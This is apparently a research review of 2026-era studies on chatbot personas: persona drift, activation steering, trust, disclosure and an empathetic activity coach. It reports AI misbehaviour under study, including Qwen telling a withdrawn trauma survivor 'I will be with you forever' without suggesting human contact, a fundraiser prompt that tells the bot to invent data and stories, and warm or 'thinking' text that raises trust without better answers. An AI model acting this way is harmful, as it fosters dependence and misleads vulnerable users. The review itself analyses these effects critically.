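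Larger models drifted less in the study by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, the opposite of what Choi and colleagues found. But the two teams measured different things. Choi and colleagues compared model sizes without assigning personas, so any change in personality counted as drift, while Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured how well a model kept its assigned persona.

As the characters faded, the replies became more like those of the same model without a persona. The number of word patterns that distinguished the two sets of replies fell by 41 per cent. If ordinary personality prompts fade in the same way, a formal or brisk chatbot will tend to become friendlier, because the default persona is friendly. A moderately warm chatbot will tend to change less, because it starts closer to the default.

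### When users talk about their feelings

The default persona can drift too. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied it in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its activations for each role. They then calculated

Assistant Axis = average activations as the default assistant − average activations across the roles

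A reply's position on this axis shows how close the model is to its default persona. The team had other language models play users in 100 conversations per subject area, each up to 15 turns long. The tested models stayed near their default persona when helping with coding and writing, but moved much further from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in the position of the model's next reply, but only about 10 per cent of the variance in how far that reply moved from the previous one. This suggests that the persona doesn't simply fade with time. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the models near the default, while emotional disclosures and pressure on them to describe their own experience moved them away from it.

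In one conversation, a simulated user confided in Qwen about a traumatic experience and increasingly withdrew from other people. Qwen, which had no system prompt, eventually wrote, "I will be with you forever", and did not encourage the user to talk to anyone else. Branch and Covaci's relational prompt produced a milder offer of company in the first reply.

Across roles, distance from the default correlated moderately with harmful answers to a later request (0.39 to 0.52). Distance is not harmful in itself, though, since the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the default but the demon produced more harmful answers.

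Lu and colleagues could limit the drift by setting a minimum position τ on the axis. If a reply's activations h fall below it along the axis direction v (scaled to length 1), the software moves them back:

new h = h + (τ − h · v) v

In a test with prompts designed to elicit harmful behaviour, this method reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on four standard tests, including one of emotional intelligence. When the team replayed the conversation about trauma, Qwen still offered support but also suggested contact with other people. Like soft prompts, the method requires access to the model's internals.

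Because the tested models had no system prompt, the experiment can't show how long the effects of a prompt for empathy last. But the default persona was least steady in the kinds of conversations developers write such prompts for. A prompt with clear limits might steady the model, while one that asks it to be the user's closest friend might move it even further from the default. To find out, a developer would have to test the prompt with users who disclose more over many turns, since a single sad message would not reveal gradual drift.

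The default persona may also be less stable in coding than those 15-turn conversations suggest. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real work sessions, mostly coding, and tested 23 models on one that lasted 9,643 agent steps. At different points in the session, they asked short personal questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. After meaningless text of the same length, a model might say it had no preferences, but after the real session it chose Python.

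Seventeen models became less assistant-like by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The change often appeared by the first measurement rather than building up steadily. Both results can be right because Ding and colleagues asked questions unrelated to the work, whereas Lu and colleagues measured the replies to the coding requests.

### When to repeat the instruction, and what to repeat

A developer can try to counter drift by repeating the persona instruction. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to do this in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with moderate or strong ADHD symptoms who was telling a friend about the school day. Judge models scored the visible symptoms from 0 to 54 after every four turns.

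Some versions repeated the full persona description, and others gave a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona in the system prompt. The software sent these either after turns 8, 16 and 24 or whenever the score had moved more than about 4.3 points from its starting value. In a fifth version, another model compared the student's current and original behaviour and wrote a specific correction. Each intervention was visible to the model for only one reply. The last column shows how much more slowly the score fell after turn 8 than without intervention.

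| Intervention | First score | Last score | Slower decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, when drift detected | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, when drift detected | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, when drift detected | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Giving reminders only after detecting drift had no clear advantage over giving them on a fixed schedule. Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers analysed moderate and strong symptoms separately.

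Specific corrections worked best by far, but the 87 per cent figure overstates their effect because it leaves out the early drop, which happened before any intervention could take effect. Over the whole conversation, the score fell by 7.7 points with specific corrections and 19.9 without intervention, so the corrections reduced the drop by about 61 per cent. The correcting model also saw the judges' ratings for each symptom and told the student which symptoms to show more or less. The same judges then rated the same symptoms again, so the corrections were partly aimed at the ratings used to evaluate them.

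Reminders on a fixed schedule also helped only briefly. The score hardly changed across intervals that included an intervention (−0.55 points with the short reminder and +0.82 with the full persona) but fell by about 5 points across the others. A developer would therefore have to repeat the instruction often. Some of the decline may reflect a lack of occasions to show symptoms, as in the earlier free conversations, so a prompt for warmth might need fewer repetitions.

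### When the software drops the system prompt

A persona can also disappear because of a software fault. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) examines a personal assistant called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. After a series of automatic status checks, the assistant began to refer to Paul as someone else and claimed that it couldn't message its user. The software had included the persona in the system prompt when a session began but left it out on later turns, while keeping the conversation history.

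Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repetitive status checks had displaced the persona, but experiments ruled this out. With the persona in the system prompt on every turn, none of 20 sessions failed, even after 15 checks. When the software sent the persona only on the first turn, 37 of 40 sessions failed, and a single check was enough. But when the first turn was a conversation with a person and included many details about Paul, the assistant stayed in character in all 20 sessions without the prompt. Putting the persona back in the system prompt restored the character in all 10 sessions.

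The fault was sometimes invisible to the user. When the user contradicted the confused assistant, it seemed normal again in only 13 of 37 sessions, and even then the persona had not necessarily returned. In follow-up tests, Fraile Navarro asked assistants that had seemed to recover this way who was speaking. Only 1 of 18 answered primarily as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 whose system prompt was intact. The tests covered one model and one kind of agent software, so the failure rates may not apply elsewhere. Developers can check for the fault by logging what their application sends to the model on later turns.

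### What this means for three-minute experiments

People who chatted with the charity fundraising bot Alex for three minutes probably saw only a few replies. A persona has little time to drift in such a short chat, so short experiments usually test it near its strongest. If the persona fades later, its effect on users may fade too, so a difference found in three minutes may not last through an hour of tutoring.

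A persona can drift even in a short chat. In the simulations by Leins and colleagues, the student's third and fourth replies scored lower than the first two. Drift might help explain why Alex's authority had so little effect on the wording, since the word counts covered ten replies per conversation. Comparing the first reply with the tenth would show whether Alex sounded authoritative at first and then faded, or whether the prompt was too weak from the start.

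A null result is harder to interpret in studies that last for weeks, because participants may have spent most of the time with something close to the default persona. Experimenters can check this by asking readers to identify the personality from late replies as well as early ones.

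## Experiments on trust and perceived risk

Participants chatted with Alex, a charity fundraiser chatbot, for only three minutes, so the experiment shows their first impressions but not whether those impressions last. Participants rated perceived risk, benevolence, competence and general trust separately, so the experiment also shows whether a personality prompt changes all four together.

### The prompts behind Alex

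Genç and colleagues built the eight versions of Alex from one template:

| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Role and goal | Alex works for the Wildlife Protection Foundation and has to persuade the user to donate |
| Persona | Optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, rational or emotional |
| Behaviour | For example, appeal with statistics and research (rational) or with personal stories (emotional) |
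| Language | For example, often use words with a positive tone (optimistic) or a negative one (pessimistic) |
| General rules | Stay under 50 words, give no web addresses, invent realistic data and stories, never name the traits |

The personas were extreme. The prompt for the pessimistic, submissive and emotional Alex told it to sob over dead animals, apologize repeatedly and never mention hope. It described donations as too late to matter, but also told Alex to explain the difference they could make. Someone who talks like this is a poor fundraiser, which affects the competence ratings because one question was how well Alex performed as a charity representative.

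The charity was fictional, so participants had no earlier opinion of it. The 360 participants lived in the EU or the UK and had all given money to charity before. Each met one version of Alex, decided how much of an imaginary €10 to give, and then filled in the trust questionnaire.

### How people rated the eight versions

The table shows the effect of each prompted quality on the four ratings, which ran from 1 to 5. The last column gives the variance explained by the prompted qualities together.

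| Rating | Difference among the eight versions | Effects of single qualities | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | p < 0.01 | Rational −0.41, depending on attitude | 3.0% |
| General trust | p = 0.06 | Pessimistic −0.22 | 1.6% |
| Competence | p < 0.001 | Rational +0.36, pessimistic −0.37 | 6.3% |
| Benevolence | p = 0.05 | Submissive +0.21 | 1.7% |

Participants saw the least risk in the optimistic rational versions and the most in the pessimistic rational ones. Statistics seem to have made an optimistic Alex look safer and a pessimistic one more dangerous. The drop of 0.41 points for rational reasoning therefore can't apply to every version. It comes from a regression that included all the combinations of qualities, and in such a model the figure normally applies only to one reference group, here presumably an optimistic one.

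People in the manipulation check often failed to recognize the rational style when Alex was pessimistic, so participants may have noticed a series of grim figures rather than calm reasoning.

General trust did not differ significantly among the eight versions of Alex, but pessimism had a significant effect on it (p = 0.02). Both results can hold because the tests make different comparisons. The overall test checks for any difference among eight groups of about 45 people, so it can easily miss a small one. The test for pessimism compares the 182 people who met an optimistic Alex with the 178 who met a pessimistic one. Genç and colleagues had predicted before the experiment that optimism would raise trust, which makes this comparison more credible.

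But they compared three qualities on four ratings, and twelve comparisons would produce 0.6 significant results on average (12 × 0.05) even if no prompt had any effect. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.004. Of the effects in the table, only the two on competence clearly meet that threshold, so the loss of trust from pessimism is plausible but uncertain.

Prompting the chatbot to be authoritative had no detectable effect on trust, perceived risk or competence. Judging by the word counts and the manipulation check, however, the prompts hardly made the chatbot more authoritative, so this result is only weak evidence about how people react to an authoritative chatbot.

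### Less trust, slightly more money

Participants offered a little more to the pessimistic versions, and attitude explained about 1 per cent of the variance in donations. Authority and reasoning had no significant effect. A second question asked participants to divide €10 between Alex's charity and one they already liked. The eight versions again differed only marginally (p = 0.05), and no two differed significantly. The pessimistic, submissive and rational Alex received the most on the first question, but its emotional counterpart received the most on the second. Such changes in ranking are common when most of the differences are due to chance.

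How people rated Alex predicted their donations much better than which version they had met. Each extra point of general trust went with €0.97 more, and each extra point of competence with €0.92 more. Ratings of risk and benevolence made no detectable difference. If these links were causal, pessimism should have reduced the average donation:

0.22 × €0.97 + 0.37 × €0.92 ≈ €0.55

Donations rose slightly instead. Either pessimism also raised them in some other way, or the ratings don't cause the donations. The second explanation is quite possible, because participants rated Alex after choosing an amount, and someone who has just offered €8 has a reason to call the fundraiser trustworthy.

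Genç and colleagues suggest that Alex's pessimism influenced people by worsening their mood. People who met a pessimistic Alex felt worse by 1.85 points on a nine-point scale, a far larger effect than any on trust. According to the negative-state relief model from social psychology, people in a bad mood help others partly to feel better themselves. The researchers call designs that exploit this tendency "affective dark patterns".

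The evidence for this explanation is weak. Psychologists dispute the theory, and the team did not test whether mood explained the effect. Across all participants, those who felt better gave more, by €0.52 per point, whereas a simple version of the theory predicts that they would give less.

### Competence raises trust more than warmth does

Alex's prompts changed perceived competence only through attitude and reasoning, whereas Kadambi and colleagues varied the chatbots' competence directly. Of their 115 participants, 58 talked to chatbots that varied in warmth and competence, and 57 to chatbots that varied in cognitive and affective empathy. Each person discussed one topic: biology, nineteenth-century American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationship advice.

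The chatbot had nine versions, which combined three levels of each of two qualities. Each participant had two exchanges with every version, for a total of 2,070 exchanges across all participants. After each pair of exchanges, participants answered ten questions, only one of which was about trust: "To what extent do you trust this AI?" The table shows how much ratings on a 1-to-7 scale rose, first from the minimal to the medium level and then from the minimal to the maximal level. A dash means no significant effect.

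| Quality in the prompt | Trust: to medium / to maximal | Human-likeness: to medium / to maximal |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +1.97 / +2.31 | – |
| Warmth | +0.54 / +0.60 | +1.02 / +1.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.53 / +0.50 | +0.33 / +0.37 |
| Affective empathy | – | +0.46 / +0.49 |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did, but it did not make the chatbot seem more human. Affective empathy, where the chatbot expresses shared feelings, made it seem more human but did not raise trust. Cognitive empathy raised both ratings, though its effect on trust may come from the competence that the prompt for it also conveyed.

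Nearly all of the gain came between the minimal and medium levels. Beyond medium, only competence raised trust further, by 0.34 points (p = 0.049). Prompting a fairly warm chatbot to be even warmer would therefore probably add little trust. However, the experiment doesn't show where an ordinary chatbot falls on this scale, because it had no version without a personality prompt.

It is also unclear why participants distrusted the minimally competent chatbot. They may have been right to trust it less because its answers were bad, or they may have been reacting to its unsure style even though its answers were good. Kadambi and colleagues did not score the answers for accuracy, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

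The design probably made the differences look larger than they would be in ordinary use. Each person encountered all nine versions, so a weak one stood out, while most users have only one version of a product. The participants were also young, with an average age of 21, and many were students who took part for course credit.

Kadambi and colleagues conclude that high warmth without competence made the chatbot seem less human, but their statistics don't support this. The interaction between warmth and competence was not significant for human-likeness (p = 0.15) or trust (p = 0.90), so they found no evidence that the effect of warmth depended on the chatbot's competence.

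Trust also did not differ detectably between personal and factual topics. Human-likeness did differ, averaging 4.09 for personal topics and 3.32 for factual ones in the warmth and competence group. Some topic groups were very small. Among people who used the chatbots that varied in empathy, only nine discussed relationships.

An experiment with a newer model suggests that extra warmth may indeed add little. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) had 407 people in the United Kingdom discuss a fictional town's flood-barrier budget with an assistant based on GPT-5.4. Every version of the assistant used the same prepared arguments. The warm versions opened with praise such as "Great question" and added emojis. Some versions explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's work or hobbies.

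Neither warmth nor these analogies significantly changed participants' emotional trust in the assistant or their trust in its competence. Participants noticed the warmth, but they rated even the neutral versions 4.49 out of 7 for warmth. Yazan and colleagues suggest that those versions may already have been warm enough.

The two studies differ in more than the age of their models. Praise and emojis are a superficial form of warmth, whereas the prompt used by Kadambi and colleagues asked for kindness, sincerity and even trustworthiness. Each participant in the flood-barrier experiment also saw only one version of the assistant, so nobody could compare the warm version with a cold one.

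### Text that shows the chatbot "thinking"

Many chatbots now display text about their "thinking" before they answer. Developers can use this text to shape users' impression of the chatbot without changing the answer. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 234 people in the United States. Each participant described a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had upset them, and GPT-4o replied once to each.

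One group saw only the replies. The other two first saw a panel with a sentence or two of "thinking" for five seconds. The text was a promise of guidance based on reliable knowledge in the expertise version, and of empathy without judgement in the emotional version. A separate prompt generated this text, and the advice for all three groups came from the same prompt.

| Average rating | No text | Emotional text | Expertise text |
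|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and trust (0 to 100) | 61.7 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| Emotional responsiveness (0 to 100) | 35.2 | 49.1 | 39.2 |
| Warmth (1 to 7) | 4.01 | 4.71 | 4.22 |
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.19 | 5.29 | 5.58 |

The expertise text raised the score for understanding and trust by 9.9 points compared with no text (p = 0.03), or about 0.37 standard deviations. The emotional text did not raise this score significantly, but it made the chatbot seem warmer and more responsive to feelings. Competence ratings did not differ significantly, although the expertise text was meant to convey competence.

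The score for understanding and trust is a weak measure of trust because only one of its four statements, "I trusted the chatbot", is about trust. The other three are about whether the chatbot understood the user's goals, needs and intentions. If the four count equally, a rise of about 13 points in each of those three would raise the average by 9.9 points without any change in trust.

The comparison with no text also combines two differences, since that group saw no panel and had no five-second wait. Several participants took the wait as a sign of effort, and one said the chatbot "was really processing before responding". Part of the gain might therefore come from any pause with a message on the screen. To separate the two, the researchers could have shown another group a neutral message for five seconds.

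Such text also disappointed some participants, who expected a detailed, personal answer after reading it and then received a short, general one. Because participants got only one reply per problem, the experiment can't show whether repeated disappointment would cancel the gain in trust.

Displayed reasoning can affect decisions as well as ratings. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew they had an important piece of information that the AI lacked. Without displayed reasoning, their final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3 per cent of the time. Brief reasoning raised this to 81.3 per cent and extensive reasoning to 81.7 per cent, so the length made almost no difference. The increase was small, but it moved participants towards the AI when they had good reason to rely more on their own judgement.

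### Why risk and trust can move separately

In the Alex experiment, trust and perceived risk were not simple opposites. Pessimism lowered general trust whether Alex argued with figures or feelings, but its relation to perceived risk depended on which Alex used. Rational reasoning affected perceived risk and competence but had no detectable effect on general trust.

The wording of the questionnaire explains some of this, because the trust statements describe extreme trust, such as depending on the chatbot "completely" and "always" relying on it. If Alex quotes a precise number of animals that died last year, a user may worry less about being misled but still be unwilling to depend on Alex completely.

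A user can also find a chatbot both useful and risky. Someone who asks about a tax return may believe the answer and still worry about having shared their income. A friendlier tone could reduce that worry without making the advice more convincing. Consistent with this, *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites earlier research in which warmer chatbots lowered perceived risk but did not increase people's acceptance of them.

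Risk ratings also depend on what people think could go wrong. Participants had little to lose in a three-minute chat involving a fictional charity and imaginary money. When they agreed that it was "risky to interact" with Alex, they may have been thinking of manipulation, privacy or AI in general. The same prompt could have a different effect in a banking app, where the possible harm is obvious.

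An overall trust score that includes reverse-scored risk answers would hide such differences. Kadambi and colleagues did not ask about risk, so their results can't show whether a more competent chatbot also seemed safer.

### How large the effects are and how far they apply

The experiments used different scales. For a rough comparison, the last column below shows each change divided by the range of possible scores.

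| Experiment | Change | Effect on the trust score | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genç and colleagues | Optimistic to pessimistic | −0.22 | 6% |
| Kadambi and colleagues | Minimal to maximal competence | +2.31 | 39% |
| Kadambi and colleagues | Minimal to maximal warmth | +0.60 | 10% |
| Kadambi and colleagues | Minimal to maximal cognitive empathy | +0.50 | 8% |
| Cox and colleagues | No text to expertise text | +9.9 | 10% |

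Apart from competence, no change moved trust by more than about a tenth of the scale, even though most comparisons were between extremes. The effect of competence is also the most likely to come partly from better answers, not only from a different manner.

The p-value and sample size imply that optimism raised trust in Alex by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the ratings were normally distributed, about 60 per cent of the people who met an optimistic Alex would trust it more than the average person who met a pessimistic one, compared with 50 per cent if optimism had no effect. A company with millions of users might care about such a difference, but it is almost useless for predicting how any one person will react.

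Each experiment collected its ratings in a single session. The ratings are useful for comparing first impressions, and random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute the differences to the prompts or the displayed text. But people normally adjust their trust as they use a system and discover its mistakes. These participants had little chance to learn, for example, whether the chatbot's sleep advice worked or that Alex's charity did not exist.

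Another uncertainty is that the models are now several generations old. Genç and colleagues and Cox and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Kadambi and colleagues used Gemini 2.0. People's reactions to a particular text probably don't depend much on which model wrote it, but different models write different text from the same prompt. A current model given Alex's authoritative prompt might sound much more authoritative than GPT-4o did, so the lack of an effect of authority is the result most likely to change with a newer model.

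When most chatbots are warm by default, users come to expect warmth, so they learn little from it about a particular chatbot and may notice a cold one more. The flood-barrier experiment by Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang suggests that this may already be happening, but it is only one study and tested only one form of warmth.

### Trust and trustworthiness

A prompt can raise a user's trust in a chatbot without making the chatbot more trustworthy. Trust is the user's attitude, whereas trustworthiness is how far the chatbot deserves that trust for a particular task. A trustworthy adviser, for example, is usually right and acts in the user's interest.

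Every version of the chatbot Alex was meant to obtain a donation, and the prompt template included an instruction to invent data and stories. In the one prompt that Genç and colleagues printed in full, Alex was told to use real disasters and species, but it still had to make up what its fictional charity did with the money. Nothing in the prompts made the optimistic Alex more honest than the pessimistic one, or gave the submissive Alex more concern for the user. Participants still rated the optimistic versions as more trustworthy and the submissive ones as slightly more benevolent.

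The "thinking" text in the experiment by Cox and colleagues had a similar effect. One participant said it "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources". The researchers had prompted GPT-4o to write text that emphasised reliable knowledge. They used the same prompt for the advice whether or not this text appeared, so the text did not improve the advice.

Users don't reliably notice when a model's displayed reasoning is bad. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave participants explanations containing deliberate errors and found that their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion. Users may therefore trust a faulty explanation if they already believe the answer.

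To find out whether trust helps users, researchers need to know when the chatbot is right. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan and colleagues had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to show they recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 suggested an answer to each question, and the researchers arranged for three of the six answers to be wrong. Participants could search the web or use other AI tools, and they earned £0.10 per question.

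Participants with more general trust in chatbots answered more accurately when this one was right and less accurately when it was wrong. Each standard deviation of additional trust multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.7 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. Across all the questions, the two effects largely cancelled out, and trust made no detectable difference to accuracy. Participants reported this trust after the quiz; it was not created by a prompt.

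The researchers also varied the chatbot's warmth. About half the participants saw answers that began with "Amazing question!" and contained emojis and emotional words. Warmth about doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer (p = 0.03), which is the result Yazan and colleagues emphasise, and nearly doubled the odds that they agreed with a right one (p = 0.057). Because the two estimates are so similar, the warm style may have made people more likely to agree whether the answer was right or wrong. The evidence is not strong, because the effect was not significant when the team combined all the answers (p = 0.08).

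Whether more agreement is good for users depends on how reliable the chatbot is. Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions and are equally likely to agree with right and wrong answers. Then

correct decisions = agreement × reliability + (1 − agreement) × (1 − reliability)

The first part counts the right answers that people accept, and the second counts the wrong answers that they reject. With invented numbers, a warmer prompt could have these results:

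| Prompt | Agreement | Reliability | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 95% | 77% |
| Warmer, equally reliable | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Warmer, less reliable | 90% | 85% | 78% |

If a warmer prompt leaves the chatbot as reliable as before, people make better decisions because they reject fewer right answers. If the prompt also causes more errors, as it did with some models in earlier tests, almost all of the benefit disappears. When a chatbot is right only half the time, as in the quiz, agreeing with it more often does not help at all. A trust questionnaire could produce the same score whether or not the warmer prompt causes more errors, so a developer also has to check how often the answers are right.

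## Experiments on what users disclose and do

Developers usually want more from users than a good rating. They may want a patient to describe a symptom or an inactive person to go for a walk. An empathetic style could change such behaviour without changing ratings, or the other way round. The charity fundraiser Alex received slightly more imaginary money in the versions that people trusted less, which hints that ratings don't always predict behaviour.

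### What people say they tell an empathetic chatbot

A chatbot that seems to understand its users may lead them to reveal more than they intended. To investigate this, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 people in the United States who had perceived empathy from a chatbot at least once. They asked participants to recall those conversations and did not vary empathy experimentally. Their recruitment advertisement mentioned empathy but not privacy, to avoid attracting mainly people who worry about their data. All 21 had used a chatbot for therapy or companionship, and 17 used one at least once a day.

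The participants described five components of empathy. Understanding, resonating (feeling the same emotion) and caring are internal, while expressing and helping are visible to others. Most participants thought a chatbot could not resonate or care, but they saw signs of understanding when it remembered a detail or recognised a feeling they had not mentioned. They also valued its validation and advice.

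People confided in chatbots even though they did not believe the chatbots felt anything for them. For one participant, the lack of real empathy made confiding easier, because there was no one to be embarrassed in front of. Another wanted a "human" element and would talk less about trauma to a chatbot that seemed robotic.

Some participants raised the risk of oversharing before the interviewer mentioned privacy. A few assumed that the makers of an empathetic chatbot would protect their data better. That assumption is unsafe, because prompting a chatbot to change its tone doesn't affect where the company stores the conversation or who can read it.

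Almost all participants said they shared more when they perceived empathy, and some had disclosed grief or trauma. Most did nothing to protect their privacy. A few typed instead of speaking because they felt they were more likely to reveal something by accident in a voice conversation. Empathy could also make people less open. When a chatbot failed at a task and then sympathised with the user's irritation, a few participants felt manipulated.

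The protections they wanted concerned both the chatbot's manner and its data:

- a way to adjust the level of empathy or switch it off
- control over whether the chatbot brings up sensitive information in a later, unrelated conversation
- clear information about who can read the conversations
- independent confirmation that the company has deleted them
- passwords for private conversations
- automatic deletion after a set period

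The interviews do not show that empathy causes disclosure. Someone with a painful story tends to reveal more and get a more sympathetic reply, so the disclosure may have produced the empathy. People also can't know how much they would have told a blunter chatbot. Cao and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses to test in experiments. They cite earlier experiments in which people disclosed more to a chatbot that talked about its own feelings, but those people may have been reciprocating, and a chatbot can talk about its own feelings without showing any understanding of the user's.

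### Longer messages about someone else's symptoms

An experiment can separate the two directions by assigning the chatbot's style at random and recording what users write. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Health Inquiry with AI*, analysed the chat logs from such an experiment, which they had run in mainland China. In it, 48 people asked a chatbot about health problems that were general, sensitive or related to mental health. The chatbot expressed empathy in words, through visual cues, in both ways or in neither, which made twelve combinations of problem and style. To protect their privacy, participants read a scenario and played the person in it.

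The original experiment measured how empathetic and authentic the chatbot seemed, along with trust, satisfaction and dependency. The new analysis covered only what participants typed after the chatbot's first reply. The team labelled each message for four acts: asking a question, expressing a concern, asserting a belief or preference, and, closest to disclosure, volunteering information that was not in the scenario and the chatbot had not requested.

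Participants wrote about 5.5 more Chinese characters per message, only a few words, when the chatbot expressed empathy verbally. Adding visual cues made almost no further difference, and visual cues alone had no detectable effect. Neither kind of empathy significantly changed how often participants performed any of the four acts.

The topic mattered much more. Participants asked the most questions about sensitive problems, such as a rash they found embarrassing. In the mental health scenarios, they expressed more concerns and volunteered more about their circumstances. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the extra characters participants typed in response to empathy may have been polite phrases, but the researchers did not count such phrases.

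This null result is weak evidence against an effect on disclosure. For questions, the estimated effect of verbal empathy was 0.96 (p = 0.54). If that figure is on the log-odds scale, as is usual for this kind of analysis, the estimated odds of asking a question were about 2.6 times as high with verbal empathy (e^0.96). The experiment could not distinguish even an increase of that size from no change.

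Participants also had little reason to hold back, since the embarrassing symptoms belonged to someone else. The experiment may therefore have missed the situation where empathy matters most, when it helps a person overcome reluctance. The interviews by Cao and colleagues involved real secrets but no comparison with a less empathetic chatbot.

### An activity coach with and without empathy

Coaching offers a more practical test because users can report how much they have walked. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues used GPT-4o to build three versions of a WhatsApp coach. All three followed the same agenda of asking about the last two days, discussing the exercise plan and offering help with stress.

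| Version | How it handled empathy |
|---|---|
| Non-empathetic | The prompt told it not to express empathy |
| Standard | It relied on GPT-4o's usual empathy |
| Empathetic | It also received instructions fitted to the user's latest message |

For the empathetic version, a classifier looked for remarks that invite an empathetic response, such as "I could have done better". The software then picked a type of response at random, weighted by how often health professionals had used it for such remarks in an earlier study. When patients hinted at their progress, for example, about two thirds of the professionals' responses were praise. The software then added a description of the chosen type to the prompt.

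The researchers first ran a pilot with 21 people, each of whom tried one version. A few minutes after their first session, participants had a second one in which they pretended that two days had passed and that they had missed their exercise goals. The non-empathetic coach generally got higher ratings for enjoyment and satisfaction, and the empathetic one for ease of use.

Li and colleagues don't treat these ratings as conclusive. The groups were small, and any difference in their ratings could come from age or gender. The nine people who tried the empathetic coach were all men, with an average age of 30, while the eight who tried the non-empathetic coach were four women and four men, with an average age of 44.

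For the main trial, the researchers therefore had everyone use all three versions, so they could compare each person's reactions across versions. They also began asking people in advance how much empathy and personalisation they wanted. The 106 people who answered leaned towards a direct coach over an empathetic one, but most wanted personalised advice.

The trial lasted six weeks, with a session every 48 hours. The coach switched versions every week, so each of the three versions ran twice. Participants were inactive or irregularly active and wanted to be more active. Of the 33 who started, 16 dropped out before trying all three versions, and the researchers excluded four others for incomplete surveys or a faulty setup. That left 13 people, ten of them women. After each conversation, they reported their average daily steps over the past two days and rated the coach's advice.

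| Average | Non-empathetic | Standard | Empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per day | 4,741 | 5,217 | 4,885 |
| Change in daily steps within a week | −96 | +82 | +99 |
| Intention to follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.36 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
| Usefulness of the advice (1 to 5) | 4.06 | 3.96 | 3.87 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The abstract reports that the more empathetic versions were associated with a larger average increase in steps, presumably the gains of 82 and 99. Those gains have reported uncertainties of ±1,141 and ±824 steps, so they provide almost no evidence about whether empathy made people walk more.

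The weekly ratings were also inconclusive. Participants rated the non-empathetic coach slightly more enjoyable (3.86 against 3.70) and the empathetic coach more sincere (5.04 against 4.55), but neither difference was significant.

The best evidence for empathy concerns change over time. Users' intention to follow the advice rose by 0.011 points per day more with the empathetic coach than with the non-empathetic one (p = 0.03), as did their confidence that they could follow it (p = 0.047). Over six weeks, each difference would add up to nearly half a point. However, both results only just reach significance, and the researchers tested many outcomes.

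The gain is relative, so intention did not necessarily rise. The paper reports a general decline in intention of 0.09 points per day, which must be a misprint, because intention would then fall almost four points on a five-point scale in six weeks. If the correct figure is 0.009, intention fell slightly with the non-empathetic coach and stayed about level with the empathetic one.

Participants did report walking more as the trial went on, by an estimated 69 steps for each day in the study, or roughly 2,900 over six weeks. The increase did not clearly depend on the version of the coach. Some participants said they felt accountable because the coach would ask again. But everyone had a coach, so the trial can't separate the coach's effect from that of the reminders, counting steps or the season. People who weren't making progress may also have been more likely to drop out.

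### Empathy that users do not notice

Many participants in the coaching trial didn't notice that the coach's empathy changed from week to week, and some rated the non-empathetic version as the most empathetic. One said in an exit interview that they "did not really care about it being empathetic".

The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro score 237 conversations for emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations, the same three qualities that Ha and colleagues measured in single replies. The non-empathetic coach scored significantly lower on all three. The standard and empathetic coaches did not differ significantly, so the instructions modelled on health professionals may have added little empathy to GPT-4o's usual replies.

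Li and colleagues conclude that empathy can motivate people without their noticing. They draw on a theory of persuasion in which cues such as a warm tone influence people who aren't paying much attention. This could be true, but to support it, the trial would first have to show that empathy changed what people did.

As further support, they report that conversations with stronger emotional reactions received higher ratings for usefulness (a correlation of 0.25) and for intention to follow the advice (0.16). Those correlations are weak, and the user could be influencing the coach, since a user who has kept to the plan gives the coach something to praise and probably also intends to continue.

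Fewer people dropped out while using the empathetic coach, but the difference could be due to chance. Of the 18 people who did not complete the six weeks, nine had their last conversation with the non-empathetic coach, six with the standard one and three with the empathetic one. If people were equally likely to leave during any version, a split at least this uneven would occur about 24 per cent of the time. Many participants complained about repetitive sessions, which are a more obvious reason to leave.

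In the interviews, the few users who noticed the empathy mostly liked it. One enjoyed it in calm periods but found the coach's reflective questions overwhelming under stress. Another said it made them "a little more attuned to the suggestions", but had at first been afraid to criticise the stress exercises in case the bot got angry. If other users feel the same, an empathetic chatbot might get better ratings partly because people don't want to upset it.

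### Loneliness and dependence after four weeks

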